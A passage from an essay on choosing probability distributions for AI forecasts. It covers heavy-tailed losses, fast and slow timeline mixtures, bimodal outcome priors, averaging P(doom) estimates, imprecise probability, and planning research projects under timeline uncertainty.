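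A normal prior is much safer for benchmark scores and the share of tasks AI can do, since neither can go above 100%. Near that limit, it can still allow impossible values. For example, N(95%, 5%) gives a 16% chance of a score above 100%. Using log-odds fixes that. The share of tasks AI can do becomes dangerous only when a formula divides by the share it can't do, as Kwa's does.

### When only the median matters

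Whether an inaccurate tail leads to a bad decision depends on what the forecaster uses the distribution for. The table assumes that every incident costs at least $1 million and that losses above that amount follow a power law.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Chance of more than $100 million | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | $3.0 million |
| 1.3 | $1.7 million | 1 in 400 | $4.3 million |
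| 1.1 | $1.9 million | 1 in 160 | $11 million |
| 1.0 | $2.0 million | 1 in 100 | infinite |

The median barely changes, so a forecaster who only wants to describe a typical incident can ignore the tail. But an insurer needs the mean, which depends on the tail. With an exponent of 1.3, incidents costing more than $100 million make up one in 400 incidents but account for a quarter of expected losses.

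The probability of crossing a threshold can be forecast even when the mean cannot, because a probability can't exceed 1. Taleb and colleagues accept this but consider such forecasts essentially useless for managing risk. That is too harsh for many AI questions. A regulator deciding when a safety rule should take effect may need only the probability that AI will pass some level of ability by a given date. The criticism is fair, though, for someone setting the size of a compensation fund.

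Models that use only the logarithm of a quantity don't depend on its mean, so the enormous mean of Lifland's required time horizon caused no problem.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to put the normal on the logarithm of the quantity, which needs no extra numbers. However, the mean then becomes very sensitive to the spread. It is 7 times the median with a σ of 2 and 23 times with a σ of 2.5, a difference few people could judge by intuition. The lognormal also still has a thinner tail than a power law.

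Student's t is a better choice when the quantity can be positive or negative and its spread is uncertain. It needs one more parameter, the degrees of freedom, and the number of comparable past cases is a reasonable starting point. It is unsuitable as a prior for the logarithm of a quantity when the mean is needed, because the quantity itself then has an infinite mean for any number of degrees of freedom, for the same reason as in Weitzman's integral.

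A forecaster can also keep a normal or lognormal for the middle and attach an explicit power-law tail, for example to the top 5% of outcomes. This makes the assumption visible, so others can argue with it, and she can cut the tail off at a physical limit. But she must estimate the exponent from very little data. The standard error of an estimated exponent is about α/√n, where n counts only the observations in the tail. With 20 observations and an estimate of 1.3, the standard error is 0.29. Within one standard error of the estimate, the tail's mean ranges from 2.7 to about 100 times the value at which the tail begins.

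A stress test is often more useful than another attempt to estimate the exponent. Nordhaus describes one for building codes in an earthquake zone. Planners work out how far from a fault people should build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeat with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance stops changing, they can ignore everything rarer. The same method works for an AI incident fund or a limit on deployment. It takes more work than a single calculation, and sometimes the answer keeps changing however low the cut-off goes. Planners then can't rely on the expected value and have to choose the largest loss they are willing to prepare for.

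## When futures split into distinct paths

Changing the tails of a bell curve doesn't help when the forecaster is mainly unsure which of several quite different things will happen. Two such questions matter a lot for AI: whether AI that automates AI research sets off a runaway feedback loop, and whether very capable AI systems keep the goals their developers intended.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI agents to improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, until they could develop AI autonomously. The researchers' predictions diverged after that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

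A larger survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), found the same division. In it, 299 AI researchers judged the argument that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance", but only 24% chose it, while 47% thought the argument was probably wrong and 29% probably right.

### Mixtures

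A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions, one for each hypothesis. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and density fᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the density of the mixture is

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$$

If each hypothesis has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the mean and variance of the mixture are

$$\mu = \sum_i w_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \mu)^2$$

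The first sum in the variance is the average uncertainty within the hypotheses, and the second comes from the distance between them.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast path, where transformative AI arrives at N(2029, 1.5), and a slow path, where it arrives at N(2045, 6). The mean is 2037, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1.5^2 + 6^2}{2} + \frac{8^2 + 8^2}{2} = 19.1 + 64 = 83.1$$

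The standard deviation is therefore 9.1 years, and the fork accounts for 77% of the variance. A single normal with the same mean and variance, N(2037, 9.1), peaks in 2037, which is too late for the fast path and somewhat early for the slow one. Its density there is 0.044, about three times the mixture's 0.014. In 2029 the normal's density is too low, at 0.030 compared with 0.134 for the mixture.

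Lifland's three growth curves and Cotra's weighted anchors were mixtures too. A mixture can have a single peak. For example, a mixture of two normals with equal weights and standard deviations has one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the slow path is very spread out, it may add only a long tail to the fast path's peak, as slow growth in effective compute did.

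### How evidence moves the weights

The table shows what the forecaster should believe if transformative AI still hasn't arrived by the start of each year.

| No arrival by the start of | Weight on the fast path | Mixture's median | Single normal's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 48% | 2034.9 | 2038.6 |
| 2029 | 33% | 2041.0 | 2039.2 |
| 2031 | 8% | 2044.4 | 2040.0 |
| 2033 | 0.4% | 2045.1 | 2040.9 |

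Over these six years the mixture's median moves by a decade, because the forecaster learns that she is on the slow path. The single normal's median moves by only about two years. It doesn't distinguish between the paths, so it still has a lot of probability in the mid-2030s, when arrival is unlikely on either path.

Evidence of fast progress has a similar effect. Suppose a new measurement points to arrival in 2029, with a standard error of 9.1 years. Combining it with N(2037, 9.1) gives N(2033, 6.4). Under the mixture, the measurement is about 3.5 times as likely on the fast path as on the slow one, so the fast path's weight rises from 50% to 78%. The fast path still peaks in 2029, while the slow path's peak moves to 2040. The single normal now peaks in 2033, where the updated mixture has a fifth of the normal's density.

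The two priors also differ in how a measurement changes the forecaster's uncertainty. If she starts with a normal prior and the measurement has normal errors, her new standard deviation doesn't depend on the measured value. With a mixture, a value near one path can leave her fairly sure of the date, while a value between the paths can leave her as unsure as before.

### One peak or two in the value of the future

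The second fork is about how well things go. Lovre's essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* starts with a deliberately simplified version of a story common on LessWrong, in which somebody builds an extremely powerful AI fairly soon. If people have solved the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals we intend) and applied the solution to that AI, the result is close to utopia. If they haven't, everybody dies. The distribution of future value then has one peak near 0% of what is possible and another near 100%.

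An argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell helps explain why the middle of the distribution might be empty. A system that optimises some quantities will often push the rest to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. A powerful optimiser with nearly the right goals could therefore produce a very bad outcome instead of a slightly disappointing one. AI Impacts put this argument to its survey respondents, and 54% of the 1,322 researchers who judged it thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

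Lovre expects a future more like the present, a compromise between many stakeholders, for four reasons. AI will probably improve gradually enough for weaker systems to change the world and make it more resilient before any system can permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI that is superhuman at mathematics may not be superhuman at anything else. Trade with AIs may be easier than people suppose. Finally, alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity is unlikely to use it for hugely ambitious moral projects.

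The first three reasons mostly lower the peak at catastrophe. The fourth also lowers the peak at utopia, because if humanity controls its AI but has modest aims, it could end up far below the best possible future. The disagreement is largely about whether any AI, company or government will gain enough power to settle the outcome alone. The November 2026 forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 weaken the first reason, since the world would have less time to adapt, but they have little bearing on whether people will be ambitious.

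Rejecting the two-peak story isn't enough to justify a bell curve over outcomes. The central limit theorem would support one if the value of the future were the sum of many harms and benefits that were partly independent, with none large enough to dominate. There are many possible harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they judged that under business as usual, the chance of a catastrophe within five years was above 10%, with a catastrophe being something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

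Suppose each of those 18 risks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the expected number of catastrophes is 1.8, the most likely numbers are one and two, and the chance of none is 15%. Suppose instead that the risks share a cause, such as reckless competition between developers, which has a 20% chance of being present. If it is present, each risk has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it is absent, none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall and the expected number is still 1.8, but there is now an 80% chance of no catastrophe and a 20% chance of about nine. The distribution has two peaks, with 1.8 between them.

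The experts' ranking suggests that shared causes matter. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities were among the five risks they expected to do the most severe harm, and both would make many of the others worse. Extinction would also have too large an effect to be one small term in a sum. A single-peaked prior is easiest to defend if a forecaster considers extinction and permanent disempowerment very unlikely and expects power to remain widely spread.

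### What AI researchers expect

The 2023 survey asked 2,704 researchers to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. The 2023 round appears to be the latest published, because AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that results from a 2024 round are still to come. The last column of the table shows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the average answers, treating the five categories as equally spaced.

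| Outcome | Median answer | Mean answer | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 19% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 7% |

The average answers have a single peak, at "on balance good", and a normal distribution fits them fairly well, though it assigns too much probability to neutral outcomes and too little to both extremes. A strongly two-peaked forecast would put nearly all the probability on the two extremes. The average answers put 32% there, compared with 42% from Müller and Bostrom's respondents a decade earlier.

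However, an average over thousands of people can hide the shape of each person's forecast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. These figures don't show how many respondents thought the middle less likely than the extremes.

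The survey's categories also cannot settle the dispute with Lovre. A future in which people are comfortable but achieve 1% of what was possible might count as "on balance good" or even "extremely good" in the survey, but it would be close to zero on Lovre's scale.

The results also depend on who is asked. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a smaller group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Three quarters of the forecasters in this group gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance.

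A single peak is easier to defend for the size of AI's impact than for its value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies up to level 10, the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10, and the remaining 30% to lower levels. But a technology as important as agriculture could turn out very well or very badly, so a forecaster's distribution can have one peak for the size of the change and two for its value.

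### Distributions over a probability

Forecasters sometimes put a distribution on the probability of disaster itself. titotal's draft post *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* uses a coin of unknown bias to explain what this can mean. If every bias is equally likely at first, three heads in a row give an 80% chance of heads on the next throw, by Laplace's rule. The distribution describes uncertainty about the coin, and its mean is the probability to bet with.

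A normal distribution is a poor choice for this, as it was for benchmark scores near 100%. With a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 9%, it puts 13% of its probability below zero. The beta distribution, which Davidson used for the chance of success in a trial, stays between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 9, it has the same mean and standard deviation as that normal. It also gives a 4% chance that the risk is above 30%, three times what the normal gives. The beta is convenient when evidence comes as successes and failures, because each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b.

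The *logit-normal* distribution instead puts a normal on the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \sim N(\mu, \sigma)$$

A normal distribution on the log-odds suits a forecaster who thinks of her uncertainty as a factor. Suppose her median risk is 5% and she is 80% sure that the odds are right to within a factor of ten. Then σ is ln(10)/1.28, or 1.8, and her 80% interval for the risk runs from 0.5% to 34%. The mean is 12%, more than twice the median. Individual researchers' answers in the 2023 survey were skewed in the same direction. Their median probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

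A logit-normal distribution has a single peak on the log-odds scale, but if it is centred on 50% and σ is greater than √2 (about 1.41), it has two peaks on the scale from 0 to 1. The same can happen with future value measured from 0% to 100%. Two people who disagree about the number of peaks may be using different scales, so they should check this first.

### Averaging over possible worlds

The 80% for the coin was an arithmetic mean. An essay entered in an AI risk contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, used a different average and reached a much lower estimate of disaster. It divided an AI takeover into six steps, all of which have to happen, and collected probabilities for each step from 42 people interested in AI risk. If uncertainty is ignored, their answers imply a risk of 18.7%. The essay then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated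 this 5,000 times. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more.

Low answers have this much influence because high ones cannot cancel them. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives a risk of 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% would not raise it. The headline estimate was 1.6%, the *geometric mean* of the odds (the nth root of the product of n odds). It implied a risk far lower than most people in the field believed.

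One commenter objected to the geometric mean. Suppose an event's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Its overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't is worth $5 on average, but anyone who used the 9% figure would turn it down. The arithmetic mean of the essay's runs was 9.65%, six times its headline figure.

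The objection is right if the runs represent worlds we might live in. The essay's author replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine different people's forecasts, and that the distribution mattered more than any single average. The second point is fair, because a funder who learns that most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds has good reason to fund research into which kind we live in. But to act now, the funder needs the arithmetic mean.

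The random draws also discard information, because somebody who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. If an optimist gives 10% to each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% to each, their own forecasts for both steps together are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Drawing each step from either person at random gives an average of 25%.

Keeping the hypotheses separate avoids this problem. titotal imagines Harriet, who gives 5% probability to a model in which AI is almost certain to kill everyone, 70% to one with a 1% chance of doom, and 25% to one where the chance is about one in a trillion. Her overall probability of doom is 5.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the first model. If AI then does something that the third model ruled out, she can drop that model and rescale the other two, which raises the total to 7.6%. News about the security of dangerous weapons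 would change the estimate within the second model but barely affect the first.

titotal's main puzzle takes the same method to an extreme. A journalist asks a humble cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that its makers will shut it down. He says that he has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist calculates the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

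Suppose the cosmologist could press a button that removes this risk forever but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The journalist's figure implies that he should press it, which titotal thinks would be crazy. Several commenters agreed with the journalist's arithmetic and blamed the prior. About 90% of the mean comes from the 1% chance that the risk is between 10% and 100%, which the cosmologist included to complete a pattern. If he refuses to press the button because he thinks the risk of shutdown is smaller, he must give that range a probability of less than about 0.26%.

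The commenters' alternatives show that "I don't know" does little to determine a probability. One pointed out that the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is arbitrary and that the mean falls towards zero as the limit does. Another tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for an unknown probability. It is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, and its mean is 50%.

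## Whether one distribution is justified, and what to do with it

The humble cosmologist had no idea how likely a shutdown was, yet the journalist still got a probability of 1 in 230 from him. Perhaps he should have refused to give a distribution at all. People raise the same doubt about AI timelines. Whether a forecaster picks a normal, a lognormal or a mixture, she gets an exact probability for every date, and her evidence may not support that precision.

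### Uncertainty without exact odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A casino faces risk, while the founder of an unprecedented kind of business faces what economists now call *Knightian uncertainty*. The same year, John Maynard Keynes similarly denied that "a numerical value can actually be given to the probability of every argument" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

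Defenders of *imprecise probability* still use numerical probabilities, but they represent a person's beliefs with a set of distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact opinion that fits the evidence. The forecaster torn between a fast path, N(2029, 1.5), and a slow one, N(2045, 6), might only be able to say at the start of 2027 that the fast path has a probability between 30% and 70%. Her median could then be anywhere from about 2030 to 2041.

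One argument for sets is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and have never seen a second coin tossed. You would probably give both a 50% chance of heads. A Bayesian can reply that the difference in evidence affects how you learn. By Laplace's rule, seeing one head on the next toss moves the tested coin from 50% to 50.5% and the untested coin from 50% to 67%. This is a good account of learning, but it gives you no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, as many people do.

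Sets also help when a forecaster doesn't know how two events are related. Say she gives 60% to AI companies automating their research by 2030 and 60% to the supply of chips keeping up until then. The probability of both can be anything from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 36%, but that assumes the events are independent, and she has no evidence that they are.

Making a single distribution very flat doesn't solve the problem, because a curve that is flat on one scale is not flat on another.

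### The dispute over AI 2027

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends imprecise beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He also argued for them in the comments under the *AI 2027* post, where he objected to the intuitive estimates behind its timelines. He argued that forecasters do well at geopolitics partly because they can keep checking their predictions against events, but they get no comparable feedback on their intuitions about AGI. Informed people have also disagreed about AGI for unusually long. He therefore saw little reason to trust those intuitions to identify a median, however wide the interval around it.

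Another commenter replied that this was an argument against giving a median for any unprecedented event. The commenter added that events can be more or less unprecedented, and that forecasters have coped reasonably well as questions got stranger. DiGiovanni agreed that this is a matter of degree, and said the range of probabilities should widen gradually as feedback gets worse.

One of the forecast's creators accepted that nobody could determine the parameters precisely. He thought the work was still valuable because it introduced new frameworks for thinking about timelines, and because numbers made the reasoning easier to inspect than prose would. When he asked what people should do instead, DiGiovanni replied that a modeller who wavers between 40 and 50 for some median, and can't find a reason to favour either, should keep both numbers and everything between them. DiGiovanni didn't want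 this taken to extremes, though. He trusted his intuition that AI was progressing too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable.

Lifland has since doubled the 45% probability he first gave to superexponential growth, which gives DiGiovanni some support. A range would have shown readers that the 45% could easily change. But people could argue about the growth curve and find the mistakes only because the forecasters had committed to a model that produced definite dates. Publishing the model with its results under several weightings would have served both purposes.

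### The Bayesian reply

The usual objection to using a set of distributions is that people have to act, and their choices reveal a probability anyway. If a funder pays for a project that is worth its cost only if AI arrives after 2035, she is acting as if she had assigned a probability to that.

DiGiovanni answers that a choice can rest on reasons other than expected value. His preferred rule, *maximality*, ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. When that leaves several options, a person can choose between them on grounds such as a duty or a promise.

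He also describes a way to tell suspended judgement from a belief in even odds. Suppose you can't say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of extinction. The open letter calling for a pause then grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and you give some weight to the signatories' views. This should tip you in favour of a pause if you had thought the odds were exactly even, but such a small piece of evidence shouldn't settle the matter if you had no idea.

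Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, made the betting argument against sets. Here is a version with AI. A forecaster's probability that transformative AI arrives by 2035 ranges from 30% to 70%, and somebody offers her two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't.

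The expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, so maximality lets her refuse A and then refuse B. But accepting both would have made her $5 whatever happened. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational person's probabilities are always exact. Other philosophers then found decision rules for sets of distributions that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some of these rules give strange results in other cases. Maximality also forbids refusing both if she evaluates the bets as a package, since gaining $5 is better than gaining nothing under every distribution. She has to think ahead to do this, which seems a modest requirement.

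*Dilation* is a stranger problem, in which evidence widens the range. The philosopher Roger White's example starts with a claim X about which you know nothing, say that some AI company has secretly automated its research. A friend who knows the truth takes a fair coin, writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. She tosses it, and "X" lands face up. If your probability for X is x, then

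$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{“X” is up}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}x}{\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)} = x$$

Before you looked, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now that you have seen "X" face up, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1 if x can. If "not X" had landed face up, the chance would have been 1 − x, which has the same range. So you knew before looking that whichever side you saw would replace your exact 50% with that range.

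Dilation can be defended on the grounds that every member of the committee has reasoned correctly. Anyone who gives X a definite probability other than 50% learns something about heads from the visible side, but the members disagree about what. *Comparative Opinion Loss*, by Eva and Stern, shows that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't peculiar to imprecise probability. It still has a drawback, because it weakens a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

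A more practical difficulty is that a set can be too wide to learn from. If the probability of a hypothesis could start anywhere from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence narrows that range. If the range is 10% to 90%, evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false moves the range to between 53% and 99%. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder) argues that this failure to learn affects far more than the extreme cases. A usable set therefore needs limits, which somebody has to choose by judgement. DiGiovanni admits this, but thinks a range with somewhat arbitrary ends is less arbitrary than one number.

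Forecasters' track records provide some support for precise probabilities. We can grade precise forecasts with a log score, and good forecasters do better than chance even on uncertain geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni replies that suspending judgement isn't the same as guessing at random, and that success in geopolitics doesn't show how much precision to trust in forecasts about a civilisation transformed by AI. This reply is stronger for the distant future than for the next few years of AI progress, where forecasters get regular feedback.

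Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Nearly everyone would find that much precision silly, so the disagreement is about how much imprecision is appropriate. For AI timelines, a forecaster can often avoid settling this by checking whether her decision would change within the range she finds reasonable.

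### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* turns that check into a procedure. In the early 1990s, Lempert and Popper were working at RAND on climate change and on Eastern Europe's move to market economies, and people could not agree on probabilities for either problem. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes asked which actions today will serve our long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

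The analyst starts with candidate plans and runs each one through many simulated futures, often thousands, without treating any set of assumptions as the right one. The analyst then uses a classification algorithm to find what the failures have in common. For example, a plan might fail mainly when AI progress is fast and regulation is late. The analyst changes the plan to deal with this and runs it again. Lempert (2015) recommends favoring plans that do well across many futures over plans that are optimal in one. It also recommends making plans adaptive, so that they change as information comes in.

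The procedure still depends on judgement about which futures are plausible enough to include and how bad a result counts as failure. If every plan fails in some future, people have to decide which failures to risk, which is hard without some idea of how likely they are. The advantage is that people estimate these probabilities at the end, when they know which ones matter and a rough range may be enough.

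This approach applies fairly naturally to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and designing policies that do acceptably in almost all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes.

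### A project that has to finish first

Suppose a researcher is choosing between three projects at the start of 2027. They need 3, 8 and 15 years, and each is worthless if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. Her median wait is 8 years, and she considers three distributions for it:

- The normal is N(8, 4) years, as in the simple compute model, without truncation.
- The lognormal has the same 10th percentile as the normal, 2.9 years.
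- The mixture is the fast and slow paths with equal initial weights, updated on the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2027.

| Chance of finishing in time | 3 years | 8 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 50% | 4% |
| Lognormal | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Mixture | 65% | 50% | 36% |

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the 8-year project's chance of finishing before AI overtakes it, because the project's length equals the median. It changes the 15-year project's chance by a factor of nine. The normal and lognormal give the 3-year project the same chance because they share a 10th percentile, but the mixture includes a fast path in which AI could easily overtake the project.

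A shorter project always has at least as good a chance as a longer one, so ranking projects by that chance alone gives the same order under every distribution. The distribution does affect how much more valuable a longer project must be to make up for its risk. To be a better choice than the 3-year project, the 15-year one must be worth 22 times as much under the normal, 4.1 times under the lognormal and 1.8 times under the mixture. The choice between them therefore depends on the distribution only if the 15-year project is worth between 1.8 and 22 times as much. The 8-year project must be worth 1.8 times as much as the 3-year one under the normal or lognormal, and 1.3 times under the mixture, so the distribution rarely matters for that choice.

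Suppose the projects are worth 1, 2 and 5 units if they finish in time. The researcher also considers a staged version of the long project, which produces something worth 0.8 after three years and another 4 after fifteen.

| Expected value | Normal | Lognormal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year project | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 8-year project | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15-year project | 0.20 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
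| Staged project | 0.88 | 1.57 | 1.97 |

The 15-year project ranks last under the normal and first under the other two original distributions. A researcher who chose a normal out of habit would have determined the project's rank without noticing.

She can eliminate two of the four plans by maximality, without choosing a distribution, because under all three distributions the 8-year project beats the 3-year one and the staged project beats the plain 15-year one. Of the two that remain, the staged project is 0.12 worse than the 8-year one under the normal and much better under the others. She should choose the staged project unless she is nearly certain of the normal.

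A stress test should also vary the median. Halving it to 4 years, with a lognormal of the same relative spread, cuts the expected value of the 8-year project to 0.39 and that of the staged project to 0.71, which is still the highest of the four. On the fast path, there is a 72% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030, in which case all four plans fail. If she takes that path seriously, she should look for something useful that takes a year.

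The staged project also gives her a natural time to reconsider in 2030, when she should have a better idea of which distribution to trust. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of completing the remaining twelve years is 4% under the normal, 24% under the lognormal and 55% under the mixture.

### Planning across the whole range

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies similar reasoning to careers and policy, and warns against planning for a single date, including the median. Under Kokotajlo's forecast for top-expert AI, there is only a 35% chance that it arrives in the most likely presidential term. A planner who assumed that term would give up any protection against an earlier arrival and any benefit from a later one.

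Ord also describes two mistakes he expects from governments. A minister who hears that experts can't rule out a late arrival may feel free to assume one. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Other ministers may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't clear until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be left.

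Ord wants most of the world to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, since that is when people will be least ready. He suspects that those already working on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the balance between the US and China in chips may be different, and the public may be angry about unemployment. Plans tailored to today's politics may then be useless. Slow work, such as founding a research field or training students, would have more time to compound.

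His example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He once thought it was too late to write another, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. More generally, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

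The 80% is only as reliable as the 1 in 5 estimate behind it. For the researcher with the 8-year median, a book that takes five years has a 77% chance of coming out in time under the normal, 72% under the lognormal and 53% under the mixture. The chance would probably be much lower for anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

The commenter who gave even odds to fully automated AI research within five years agreed that timelines should be broad, but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. They argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present, and that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. They also expected work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late arrival would be if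 AI came early. They took most seriously the counterargument that work on making a good future better, rather than on avoiding disaster, might have more influence if AI comes late.

Much of this disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let p be the probability of early arrival, and suppose that an hour of work aimed at early arrival does L times as much good, if AI comes early, as an hour aimed at late arrival does if AI comes late. If neither kind of work helps in the other case, the early-focused hour is better when

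$$pL > 1 - p$$

With Ord's 1 in 5 chance for the next five years, L has to be more than 4. With the commenter's even odds, it only has to be more than 1. If the early-focused hour also does half as much good as the other when AI comes late, Ord's threshold falls to 2. So someone with Ord's timelines could still accept the commenter's advice if they found the arguments about leverage and transfer convincing.

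This comparison applies to the next hour of work, and L should fall as more people focus on early arrival and take the best opportunities. Ord therefore considers the whole community's portfolio, which should include some long projects even if most of the effort goes into short ones. Another commenter doubted that the community was as well hedged against early arrival as Ord thought. They saw too much alignment research compared with work on slowing AI down, and almost no research on how to solve other problems if AI came soon.
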